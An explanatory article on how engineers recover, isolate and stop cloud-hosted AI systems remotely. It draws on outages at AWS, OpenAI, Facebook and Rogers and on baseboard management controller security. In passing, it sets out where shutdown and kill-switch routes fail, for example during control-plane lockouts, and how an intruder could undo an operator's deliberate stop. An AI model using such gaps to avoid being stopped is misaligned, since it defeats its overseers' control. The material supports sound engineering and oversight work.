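# Recovering and remotely stopping AI systems that run in the cloud

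## What does it mean to recover an AI system that runs on someone else's machines?

Cloud-hosted AI runs on servers in data centres and reaches its users over the internet. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do many of the assistants and coding tools that companies build on large language models. The people who depend on such a system seldom know which building it runs in, and they have no physical access to the machine. When the system malfunctions, meaning that it departs in any way from its intended operation, someone has to inspect, restart, isolate, stop or restore it from a distance. All of these actions count as remote intervention.

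Several parties may have to carry out the recovery. The cloud provider owns or runs the data centres and rents out computing power. The developer trained the model and usually maintains it. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. Either the cloud provider or the developer can be the deployer's vendor, meaning the outside company it depends on. One firm can hold several of these roles at once.

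Users are experiencing more frequent outages. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a post about a study by the network-measurement company Ookla, reports 6 days of high disruption across four AI assistants and two cloud platforms in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The study counted complaints from users in the United States, not measured failures, so part of the rise may come from more people noticing outages. There is less research on how these services recover. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, found only limited studies, and two detailed accounts of how engineers responded to such failures both use records from a single company, Microsoft.

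### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on a hosted model. Before the model can answer an employee's question, the employee must log in with an account that the insurer manages, and the assistant must present a key that the vendor issued to the insurer. The insurer can close the account or stop using the key, but the vendor runs the system that checks the key. If that system fails, the insurer can't use the model even if the model itself is working. On 13 November 2026, users had trouble logging in to Claude.ai and Claude Code. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, their developer, Anthropic, reported the problem at 9:58 UTC, deployed a fix at 11:05 and declared the incident over at 11:58.

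After the identity check, the request reaches the model endpoint, the address that accepts requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how this works in a service at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request, and a load balancer sends it to a group of machines with spare capacity, using regular health probes to avoid the ones that have failed. The load balancer also groups requests into batches and limits how much text can wait for processing. Whoever sells access to the model controls this layer. This can be the developer or a cloud provider that offers the developer's model on its own platform.

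Behind the endpoint, other software assigns work to servers. Microsoft's service uses Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that assigns packaged programs to machines. Here it assigns the inference engine, the program that loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and computes the answer. The model's seller usually controls this software too, on machines it owns or rents.

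The cloud provider usually owns the server, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. If the server stops responding over its normal network, engineers need out-of-band access, a separate path to the machine that the deployer does not have.

The building comes next, and its operator controls the cooling and the power as far as the utility's cables. *Incidents in the news*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on Google's incident report, describes how Google's London-area data centre in the zone europe-west2-b had two independent feeds from its main utility, either of which could carry the load. Batteries could supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators started, and someone could switch the site to a standby utility by hand. In October 2026 engineers opened the breaker on one feed for maintenance. An unrelated cable fault followed, and on 19 October the site had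 a power outage despite these backups.

How much of the stack the vendor runs depends on what the deployer bought. Microsoft is responsible for operating the whole application when it sells a finished product such as its Copilot assistant, including the model's life cycle and the safety systems. When customers build their own applications on a Microsoft platform, the company shares responsibility for the design, tuning and integration of the model and still runs the underlying services. In both cases, Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* assigns the customer responsibility for inputs, acceptable-use policies and the oversight of staff. Only an organisation that keeps the system in its own data centre owns the whole stack. The insurer in the example can therefore disconnect its assistant in a minute but cannot restart the server that runs the model.

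### Control plane and data plane

These layers can also be divided into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane is the part of a computing service that does the work, such as answering requests to a model. The control plane starts, stops, configures and tracks the machines that do this work. The terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data and the control plane sets the rules for moving them.

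The difference matters if, for example, the insurer's assistant runs on twenty rented servers and the cloud provider's control plane fails. The servers keep answering questions, but nobody can add more to handle the midday rush or replace any that break.

This happened on a large scale at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the event to a fault in the automation that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the fault left the database's address record in the Northern Virginia region empty. The control plane for rented servers keeps a lease on every physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on the database. As these checks failed, the leases expired. A machine without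 a lease could not host a new server, so customers who requested one got an insufficient-capacity error.

Servers that were running before the event stayed healthy, although some load balancers in front of servers dropped connections. Engineers repaired the original fault, in the address record, at 2:25 AM. The control plane then had so many leases to renew that attempts expired before they could finish, and server launches did not fully recover until 1:50 PM, more than eleven hours later.

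Control planes are more likely to fail than data planes, and AWS's *Control planes and data planes* attributes this to their greater complexity. Launching a server involves finding a machine with room, attaching storage and a network, issuing credentials and more, whereas a running server only has to keep running. AWS's *Static stability* recommends paying for spare servers beforehand, so that recovery does not depend on launching new ones during a failure.

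A lapsed lease also blocked further state changes for the servers on a machine, and the changes AWS tracks through the lease include shutdowns and reboots. The separation that keeps a useful AI model answering during a control-plane failure would also keep a harmful one answering, unless someone could cut it off at another layer, such as by revoking its credentials or closing the endpoint.

### Three kinds of malfunction

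Hosted AI systems malfunction in three ways: hardware faults, software or configuration errors, and harmful behaviour by the model itself. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) sorted severe incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 by cause. Infrastructure problems, including worn-out GPUs and network and storage trouble, caused 27.2% of them. Configuration mistakes caused 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, operator errors 12.7%, and customers' misuse of the service the rest. In one case, engineers doing maintenance configured far fewer copies of a model than the traffic required.

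In nearly all such cases, the right response is to restore service. The system was doing something people wanted until a part broke or someone changed a setting, and they lose out every hour the service is interrupted.

Harmful model behaviour differs from other failures because it can occur when the hardware is sound and the software runs as configured. The model may give dangerous instructions or take actions that nobody authorised. Restarting the server loads the same weights and brings back the same behaviour, so the vendor or the deployer may have to withhold the service until someone has found the cause or put an earlier model in its place. Withholding the service can also harm people who rely on its answers, and for a mild fault that harm can outweigh the benefit.

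Telling these kinds of failure apart takes work. Chen and colleagues found that faulty GPUs can make a model produce gibberish, so strange output may mean that the processor needs replacing rather than the model. They also found that 3.8% of severe incidents were failures of the filters that screen prompts and answers, which may let harmful text through or block harmless requests. This is their closest category to harmful behaviour by a model, so although their figures are a good guide to how cloud services break, they are a poor guide to how often the model itself is at fault.

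### Measuring recovery

Engineers use several terms to describe how dependable a system is, and the differences between them matter once something has failed. AWS's *Reliability* defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function correctly and consistently when expected to. Availability is the share of time a system is ready for use. Recoverability is how completely and quickly a system can return to a known good state after a malfunction.

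AWS's *Availability* gives the standard estimate:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

The mean time between failures is the average time from the start of normal operation to the next failure. A service that averages 1,000 hours between failures and takes 4 hours to repair is available 1,000 / 1,004 of the time, or 99.6%, which leaves about 35 hours of interruption a year. If the repair takes 1 hour and the service fails just as often, availability rises to 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%, and the yearly interruption falls below 9 hours.

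The same percentage can also describe very different systems. A system that fails once per 10,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair also has 99.9% availability. It fails a tenth as often as the system with the 1-hour repair, but takes ten times as long to bring back. An organisation that can tolerate brief interruptions but not a lost working day should prefer the system with the 1-hour repair, even though it fails more often.

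Each layer that a request must pass through lowers the availability of the whole path. If there are five layers, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, the path is available about 99.5% of the time. Duplication raises availability. Two independent components at 99.9%, either of which is enough, give 99.9999% in theory. This gain depends on both components being in service. When the trouble occurred at Google's London site, maintenance had already taken one of the two power feeds out of use.

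Real repair times can be far longer than those in the worked example. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours. However, about 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, and engineers could leave a minority of them until business hours.

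Availability also doesn't measure whether an AI system is behaving well. Operators often calculate it as successful responses divided by valid requests, and a harmful answer that arrives promptly counts as successful, so a model could misbehave all day and still have 100% availability.

Organisations set their own recovery targets with two further measures. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest interruption an organisation will accept. If the insurer sets an RTO of four hours and its assistant fails at nine in the morning, the assistant must be back by one. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organisation will accept losing. Suppose a developer sets an RPO of 30 minutes for a training run and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, every half hour. If the run crashes at 2:50 after a checkpoint at 2:30, it loses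 20 minutes of training, which is within the objective. A model that only answers requests does not normally alter its weights, so its RPO applies to the data around it, such as conversation records and customers' files.

Organisations choose both figures, as AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* makes plain, but choosing a target doesn't ensure that it will be met. The insurer may choose four hours while its vendor takes ten. Switching a system back on may not complete the recovery either. *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), sets a separate allowance, the work recovery time, for verifying that the system and its data are intact. After harmful model behaviour, that check could well be the longest part of the recovery, because a model can respond without being in a known good state.

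### The basic interventions

There are six basic interventions, and they differ in how far someone can take them back.

| Intervention | What the engineer does | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Reads logs, measurements and settings | Nothing to undo |
| Restart | Shuts a program or server down and starts it again | No: whatever was only in memory is lost |
| Isolate | Cuts a system off from its network, its users or its credentials | Yes, by reconnecting it, though interrupted requests fail |
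| Roll back | Returns software, configuration or a model to an earlier version | Usually, if someone kept the newer version |
| Stop | Ends the work and leaves the system off | Yes, if the weights and data survive and the means of starting it works |
| Restore | Replaces damaged or lost data with a saved copy | Only if someone first saved the state it overwrites |

A kill switch is a means, prepared in advance, of stopping an AI system or isolating it by cutting off its access.

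Engineers use some of these tools far more than others. In the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, staff took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of cases, mostly because the problem was temporary. They made an urgent change to code or configuration in 28%, restarted machines in 9% and redirected traffic in 4.5%. They deleted a deployment, the running installation of a model, once. Rollback was more common in the earlier incidents, where Chen and colleagues credit it with 15.2% of fixes. Nearly all of this work was done to restore service, so it provides little evidence of how well the same teams could withhold a service.

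The order of the steps matters when the cause is unknown. A restart is quick and often works, but it erases memory, which may hold the best evidence of why a model misbehaved. Isolating the system first ends the harm to users and preserves that evidence. Stopping the system is usually the cautious choice, provided that the control plane is healthy. On the night of the AWS failure, a customer who shut down a working server to replace it might have had to wait until the next day for the new one.

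## How do engineers reach a server that has stopped responding?

A server can stop responding because its operating system has crashed, its network settings are wrong, a cable has failed or the power is off. These faults look alike from a distance, so engineers start with the ordinary way of connecting and then try others that need less of the server to be working.

### From remote login to a technician in the building

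Engineers ordinarily log in over the network, usually with a program called SSH (Secure Shell), and can then read logs, change settings and restart programs. The server has to be healthy enough to run its side of the login program, so remote login often fails when the service does.

Engineers can next try the cloud provider's console, a web page where customers manage the servers they rent. Most rented servers are virtual machines, which software creates by dividing one physical computer into several that behave like separate ones. From the console, a customer can restart a virtual machine whose operating system has hung, or move its disk to a healthy machine and repair the files there. These commands pass through the control plane, so a failure like the one at AWS in October 2025 can block them.

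A serial console is a text connection to a server that bypasses its network settings. It shows the operating system's startup messages, followed by a login prompt. If an engineer accidentally writes a firewall rule that blocks everyone from logging in remotely, the engineer can still log in through the serial console and delete the rule. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer customers virtual serial consoles. However, many cloud servers accept only cryptographic keys over the network and have no password, so customers can't log in through the console unless they have set a password beforehand.

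The provider controls most of the remaining routes. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board, can restart and reinstall the server even when its operating system has stopped working. A management network, separate from the one that carries customers' traffic, connects the BMCs and the equivalent ports on routers and switches. If that fails too, a technician has to go to the building to swap a part, reseat a cable or pull a plug.

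| Way in | What must still work | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | The operating system, the normal network and the login system | Whoever runs the operating system, usually the customer on a rented server |
| Provider's console | The provider's control plane and login system | The customer, for its own servers |
| Serial console | Enough of the operating system to show a prompt, and the provider's path to it | The customer in virtual form, the provider for the physical machine |
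| BMC | Standby power, the BMC's own software and a network path to it | The provider, and some customers who rent whole physical servers |
| Management network | Its own switches, links and power | The provider |
| Technician | Transport, permission to enter, and doors that open | The provider or the building's operator |

The insurer in the earlier example has none of these and can only report the fault and wait. *Navigating Infrastructure Outages* (Toonk, 2024), a network engineer's reflections on two decades of outages, notes that losing management access is more of a problem for people who run physical hardware than for those who run on AWS. That is true for the customer, but the problem has moved to the provider, whose engineers still need a way to reach the machine.

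### How a BMC restarts and reinstalls a server

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued joint advice on baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in 2023. CISA's announcement described these controllers as components that operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the system is shut down (CISA, 2023).

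A BMC has its own processor and memory, so it keeps running when the server's main processors crash. It draws a small standby current from the server's power unit, which supplies it whenever the server is plugged in, even if everything else is off. The BMC connects to the network through either a dedicated port or one it shares with the server. Sharing saves a cable and a switch port, but it makes the BMC depend on the network that the engineers may be trying to avoid.

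The BMC collects sensor readings such as temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speed, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of the advice. Engineers can also use it to read the server's logs and to turn the server off and on again, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

Most modern BMCs accept commands through Redfish, an industry standard. An engineer's program sends a web request to the BMC's address, much as a browser requests a page, and receives a structured description of the server in return. Other requests change something, for example by turning the power off. Because many manufacturers support the standard, one script can manage servers from several of them. For a hung server, the work typically goes like this:

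1. The engineer connects to the BMC over the management network and logs in.
2. The engineer reads the power state, sensors and event log, and saves whatever the server last printed on its console. This comes first because a restart erases the server's memory.
3. The engineer requests an orderly shutdown. A hung operating system will not respond, so after a few minutes the engineer orders the BMC to cut the main power. The BMC stays up on standby power.
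4. The BMC turns the main power back on, and the engineer watches the start-up messages from a distance. If the server starts normally, the engineer can stop here and look for the cause.
5. If the server hangs again, the engineer sets it to start once from an installer instead of its own disk. The installer can come from another machine on the network, or from a file that the BMC presents to the server as though someone had inserted a USB drive.
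6. The installer overwrites the system disk and other software restores the configuration. The engineer tests the server before giving it any work.

At a large provider, software does most of this without waiting for a person. But the server needs to find the machine that holds the installer in step 5, and it needs a current copy of its configuration in step 6. A BMC can't repair a burnt-out power unit or a faulty memory chip. Occasionally the BMC itself hangs, and the usual fix is to cut all power to the server, through a remotely controlled power strip or by hand.

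### Rogers, July 2022

These methods work only if the engineer can reach the management network. On 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, could not reach theirs. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, describes the incident in detail.

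Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, the central routers that carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. It first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating as the earlier phases succeeded. The sixth phase was rated low risk, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory. At 4:43 a.m. they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the core. The core routers had no overload protection, and within 15 minutes the excess routing information had disabled them. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call the emergency services.

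Rogers' management network ran over the core network that failed, so staff working remotely could no longer access the routers. The network operations centre had no backup link from another company, and Rogers had to send people to the sites to access the routers in person. Many staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and home internet, which made it hard to assemble the team. Staff took 2 hours and 7 minutes to reach the operations centre, and Rogers took close to five hours to dispatch SIM cards from rival carriers to its remote sites.

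Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Without access, engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes in the same overnight maintenance period and did not know which to undo. At first they concentrated on the core routers, but the fault was in the routers feeding them. Xona Partners attributed the delay to both the lost access and the number of changes made in one period, but did not estimate how many hours each added. Services came back gradually, and the outage lasted until about seven the next morning.

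Some routers can undo such a change without anyone having to get back in. An engineer makes the change provisionally, and if they do not confirm it within, say, ten minutes, the router returns to its previous settings. Toonk recommends this automatic rollback because an engineer who is cut off by a change cannot confirm it, so the router undoes it. Rogers had not set it up, and Xona Partners thought it unclear whether it would have helped in this case.

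After the outage, Rogers built a physically and logically separate management network, added backup links from other companies and gave its crisis teams phones on other networks. The CRTC wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that these measures had addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers had confirmed carrying out the reviewers' further recommendations.

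### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, now called Meta, lost its normal and emergency routes to its servers at the same time. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), one of the company's reliability engineers, in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

Facebook (2021) published an explanation the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. A tool that audits such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

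The failure then spread to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, which turns a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. Facebook's DNS servers sat in smaller sites outside the main data centres. The company had designed them to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because it assumed the fault would be in their own site's connection. When the whole backbone went down, every site lost contact and stopped advertising its DNS servers, so the rest of the internet could not find them even though they were still running.

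Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the primary and the out-of-band networks were down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also failed, because they relied on DNS. The company sent engineers to the data centres, but this took time because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access.

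Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reported that employees could not get into their offices and that their digital badges had stopped working. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, citing other news reports, said that engineers could not physically enter the data centres. Facebook's explanation does not mention badges. It confirms only that it took extra time to activate the secure access procedures engineers needed to enter the data centres and work on the servers. The delay at the data centres is therefore well established, but the claim that electronic locks there failed with the network is not. Retellings of the outage often confuse the reported badge failures at offices with the slow security procedures at data centres.

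Once the backbone was back, the engineers could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and crashed services again. Facebook had practised for this in what it calls storm drills, in which staff deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped with the restart, but none had simulated the loss of the entire backbone. Rogers similarly limited how many phones could rejoin its network at a time.

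### Testing whether the emergency route is independent

Rogers and Facebook both had an emergency route, but it failed when they needed it. At Rogers, the emergency route failed because it shared a network with the normal one. Facebook did not explain why its out-of-band network went down, so engineers can learn less from its case about how to prevent such a failure. Engineers can test an emergency route by supposing that each thing the normal route depends on is gone, one at a time, and checking whether the emergency route still works.

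Most out-of-band systems themselves run over the internet, as Mauch (2021) pointed out in *Disaster Recovery Process*, a message to a mailing list for network operators the day after the Facebook outage. A second carrier helps only if its cables and routers are separate from the first one's. Xona Partners suggested satellite links for remote sites, which avoid the problem of two carriers running cables through the same trench.

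Power needs the same check. A BMC runs on standby current from the server's own power supply, so it shuts off if the rack loses power. If the management network's switches have no battery or generator, engineers can't reach even a working BMC during a power failure.

Engineers can easily overlook their dependence on name lookup because people rarely type numerical addresses. When name lookup failed at Facebook, engineers lost access to tools that may still have been working. An up-to-date list of numerical addresses lets engineers find servers when lookup fails, and it takes almost no effort to keep one somewhere that opens without name lookup.

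Many organisations check every password, including those for BMCs and routers, against one central identity system. This makes it easy to remove a departing employee's access, but if the identity system fails, nobody can log in to repair it. The usual solution is break-glass access, an emergency account or route that works without the normal login system. Staff keep its password in a safe or split it between several people, set an alarm to go off whenever anyone uses it, and change the password afterwards. The account must be set up on the BMC or router itself, because one that needed the central system's approval would fail when that system did. A login alone may not be enough, as OpenAI's engineers found in December 2024 when an overloaded control plane kept them from removing the software that was overloading it.

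Engineers may also have to get through electronically locked doors to reach a server. In *Disaster Recovery Process*, a reply to Mauch, Shultz (2021) called for physical keys to any room with electronic access control, and warned against storing the keys behind the system they are meant to bypass. He also wanted door systems to have a fallback on the local network. Shultz treated the badge failure at Facebook as apparent rather than proven, but his advice is sound whether or not the badges failed.

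An organisation can pass all five checks on a diagram and still fail, because diagrams go out of date. Mauch urged operators to rehearse the backup procedure with someone who will challenge assumptions, for example that mobile phones will work. That assumption failed at Rogers nine months later. Xona Partners took the lack of backup links there as a sign that the company had not thoroughly practised its disaster recovery plan. A convincing rehearsal would disconnect the production network from one site and require the team to restart a server there.

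### The security cost of a way in

Attackers can also use any emergency route into a server, and the BMC is especially valuable to them. It works beneath the operating system, so security software running on the server can't monitor it. Yet organisations frequently overlook effective defences for these controllers, according to Neal Ziring, the NSA's technical director for cybersecurity (NSA, 2023). CISA likewise said that people often neglect strong credentials, updates and separation from other networks.

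In March 2025, Eclypsium, a company that sells security for this layer of hardware, disclosed a serious flaw in MegaRAC SPx, a widely used BMC program from the firm AMI. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists releases from 12 up to 12.7 and from 13 up to 13.5 as affected.

The weakness lies in the Redfish Host Interface, which lets a server's own operating system communicate with its BMC. The BMC trusted requests that came through this interface. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker could send a request from elsewhere and make it appear to come from the server itself by putting a false value in the header, which carries details such as the sender's address. The BMC then gave the attacker full administrative control without a password.

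CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 because it had evidence that attackers were using it. Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to fix the flaw or stop using the product. Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw to enter the catalogue. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or victims or give the number of servers involved.

Eclypsium also says an attacker with this access could install malicious software beneath the operating system, destroy components with excess voltage, or trap servers in a loop of restarts that operators could not break without going to the building. An attacker who reached one BMC might spread to thousands across a management network. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, is describing what the flaw permits rather than reporting actual attacks. Still, the risk follows from what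 a BMC is for, since an intruder could use the same controls as an operator to stop every server in a hall. The intruder could also turn a server back on after the operator had stopped it on purpose.

In 2019 Eclypsium showed that someone could rent a whole physical server, plant malicious software in its BMC and return it, and that the software would still be there when the next customer rented the server. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove it, because the BMC is a separate computer inside the server.

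The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a scheme for this problem. It applies to firmware, the low-level software stored in hardware such as BMCs, network cards and GPUs. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft of the scheme, warned that a successful attack on firmware could leave a machine permanently unusable, or unusable until its manufacturer reprogrammed it. The draft set out three principles:

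- Protection keeps firmware and its important settings intact, for example by making sure that an update is authentic before the device accepts it.
- Detection finds out when something has corrupted the firmware or settings.
- Recovery restores them to an intact state, either after the device detects corruption or when an authorised person forces it.

The final version, Special Publication 800-193, followed in May 2018, and NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes the same three mechanisms. A manufacturer can meet the scheme at different levels. According to the website of AMI, which made the flawed program, a "protected" machine may be unable to repair itself fully after an attack, a "recoverable" one can detect corruption and repair it, and a "resilient" one meets every guideline.

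The scheme recovers only firmware and its settings, so the operating system, the model's weights and the users' data all need separate copies. It would also have given only partial protection against CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's genuine code that an attacker could use to switch servers off without altering the firmware. The remedies were to install the corrected version and to keep BMCs on a network that outsiders can't reach.

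A separate management network therefore improves both security and recovery. A backup link from a second carrier or a break-glass password in a safe also makes recovery more likely, but gives the organisation one more thing to guard. Facebook acknowledged that its security measures had slowed its recovery, but judged the trade-off worthwhile because it needs the security every day and expects such outages to be rare. A six-hour wait could be much harder to accept for a system that someone may have to stop urgently.

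### Hardware nobody can visit

Some operators have tried doing without technicians. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel cylinder full of servers onto the seabed off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, as part of a research programme called Project Natick. Nobody could open the cylinder during its roughly two years there, so when a server failed, the others had to run without it.

Six of Microsoft's 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), against eight of the 135 in a comparison group on land (5.9%). Microsoft's researchers suspected that the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder had prevented corrosion, and that having no people around to bump the equipment also helped. With only 14 failures in total, these rates are rough estimates. The servers also ran much cooler than the dense racks of GPUs that AI companies now install.

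Operators can use this comparison to plan for a site where repairs aren't possible. If an operator wants 800 servers still working after five years, and failures continue at a steady pace, about 1.7% would fail at the underwater rate and about 14% at the rate on land. The operator would need to install about 814 servers underwater or 930 on land. These are averages, so a careful operator would add more. For spare servers to replace repairs, software has to detect each failure and move the work elsewhere, as it already does when a GPU fails during training. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer running underwater data centres.

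Interest has since moved to data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful but a repair visit would be far harder. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 GPU in November 2025. In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites carrying its own AI chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. As of early 2026, Starcloud's satellite was the only one of these projects in orbit, and nobody had published a failure rate for AI hardware in orbit that could be compared with Natick's.

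Satellites have long used watchdog timers to recover from a hung computer. A watchdog timer is a simple circuit that working software resets at regular intervals. If the software hangs and the resets stop, the circuit restarts the processor without a command from the ground. A restart fixes a crash but not a burnt-out chip, so the operator also needs a spare that went up on the same launch.

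## Why can a failure lock out the people trying to fix it?

Broken networks kept engineers at Rogers and Facebook from reaching their machines. Overload can also lock engineers out, because a control plane with more work than it can handle may not accept the command that would reduce that work, even from an engineer with the right password and a good connection.

### OpenAI, December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. They included ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a monitoring tool the company had installed to make its services more reliable.

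OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters, groups of servers that Kubernetes manages together. The new tool collected measurements from each cluster's control plane, and its settings made every server in the cluster send requests there that took a lot of work to process. Each request also took more work in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster with ten times as many servers would send ten times as many requests, each taking ten times as much work, and its control plane would have a hundred times as much to do. OpenAI had tried the tool a day earlier on a test cluster and seen nothing wrong, because only clusters above a certain size had the problem. Its engineers had also checked how much memory and processor time the tool would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

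DNS caching delayed the visible damage. Programs in a cluster find one another by name through DNS, and each server caches the addresses it has recently looked up. When the control planes failed, DNS failed too, but programs kept using the cached addresses for up to 20 minutes, and the rollout continued during that time. Once the cached addresses expired, programs could no longer find each other and users' requests failed. The servers then all needed fresh addresses at once, which put even more load on the control planes.

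The rollout ran from 2:51 to 3:20 pm Pacific time. Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and by 3:16, when the first customers noticed trouble, the engineers knew the cause. They only had to remove the tool, but the command to remove it had to go through the control plane that the tool had overloaded. They tried three ways back in at the same time:

- They shrank the clusters, so that fewer servers were sending requests.
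- They blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface, which kept out new expensive requests while it caught up.
- They gave the control plane more computing capacity, so that it could work through the waiting requests and accept the fix.

OpenAI doesn't say which of these helped most. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, and engineers moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could. Some of the others stayed impaired because their programs all tried to download what they needed at once, and engineers had to intervene manually. The last cluster recovered at 7:38, which was 4 hours and 22 minutes after the engineers had found the cause.

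In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024), an outside engineer, disputes one detail, drawing on his experience at Render, a hosting company that had a similar failure in January 2022. He points out that Kubernetes DNS servers need the control plane when they start up but can then answer lookups from memory. He suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the same machines as the control plane, a common default, and that the overload or the attempted repair restarted them. He had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's setup, but if he is right, a small settings change would have kept many of the services running while the engineers were locked out.

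In December 2024, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee access to an overloaded control plane, and promised break-glass mechanisms that would work "in any circumstances". On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on its GPU servers restarted a networking program, which conflicted with another one and deleted the servers' network routes. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%. Engineers had to reinstall the affected servers, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass tooling to reconnect the servers. The outage shows that the company had prepared for too few kinds of lockout, though not that it broke its December promise, which concerned access to an overloaded control plane.

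Failures in the same period were much shorter when engineers kept their access. On 24 June 2025 a wrong routing rule made most requests to one of OpenAI's main interfaces fail, and OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes. Two weeks later someone deployed faulty code to a control-plane cluster that was meant mainly for low-priority work but was also managing some models that customers were using. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that a quick rollback limited the disruption to about 20 minutes for one model and 35 for search.

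### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with an empty address record for the DynamoDB database, but most of the delay came after engineers had repaired it. AWS uses automation to keep the database's addresses current as it adds machines and removes broken ones. One program, the DNS Planner, draws up a plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in different data-centre zones, so that losing one doesn't stop the updates. On the night of the outage, two of them interfered with each other:

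1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main address for the region and replaced the latest plan with its own, which was now very old. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
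4. The fast Enactor finished its work by deleting very old plans, among them the one that the slow Enactor had just put into effect. This removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the record. Gupta (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, describes the underlying mistake in his talk *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* as assuming that a program will always run fast enough. He says that avoiding this assumption is one of the most basic lessons in his field.

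Engineers identified the address record as the source at 12:38 am, 50 minutes after the failure began. By 1:15, temporary fixes had let some internal services reach the database again and had repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the record by hand at 2:25.

Servers that were already running had stayed healthy, but the system that managed them was stuck, because its attempts to replace the expired leases kept timing out and going back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this situation. Its engineers worked cautiously to avoid making things worse, and tried several fixes before one worked. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management system's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every physical machine in the region had a lease.

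Customers could launch servers again, though AWS still refused many launch requests in order to limit the load. The backlog then moved to the system that sends each new server its network settings, and until 10:36 some new servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, and the results alternated between failing and passing. Software responded by taking load balancers out of service, including healthy ones, until engineers switched off this automatic response at 9:36. AWS began lifting its limits at 11:23, and launches were back to normal at 1:50 pm.

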